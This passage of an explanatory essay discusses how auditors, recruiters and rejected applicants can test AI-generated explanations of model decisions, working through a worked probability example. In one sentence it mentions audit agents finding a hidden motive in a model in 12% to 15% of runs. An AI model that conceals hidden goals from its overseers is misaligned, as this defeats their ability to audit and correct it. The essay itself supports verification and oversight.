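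An auditor's main advantage is that she can test an explanation before acting on it. Suppose an explainer gives a cause for each of ten rejections and is right about two. An applicant who receives one of these explanations has a 20% chance of getting a true one. An auditor can change the supposed cause in each application and run the model many times. If her test confirms every true cause and 5% of the false ones, she will keep on average 2 true causes and 0.4 false ones, so about 83% of those she keeps are true. An explainer that is usually wrong, such as the audit agents that found a hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs, can therefore be useful to her if she can test its explanations.

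Lay readers can get some of this advantage if the explanation comes with something they can check, such as the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. A recruiter could similarly ask for the lines of the résumé that support a rejection and for the best argument against it.

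The applicant has fewer options. He can check the employer's reason against his résumé to see whether it is true of him, but this won't show whether the model used it. To find that out, he needs someone with access to the model to run it again on a changed application.
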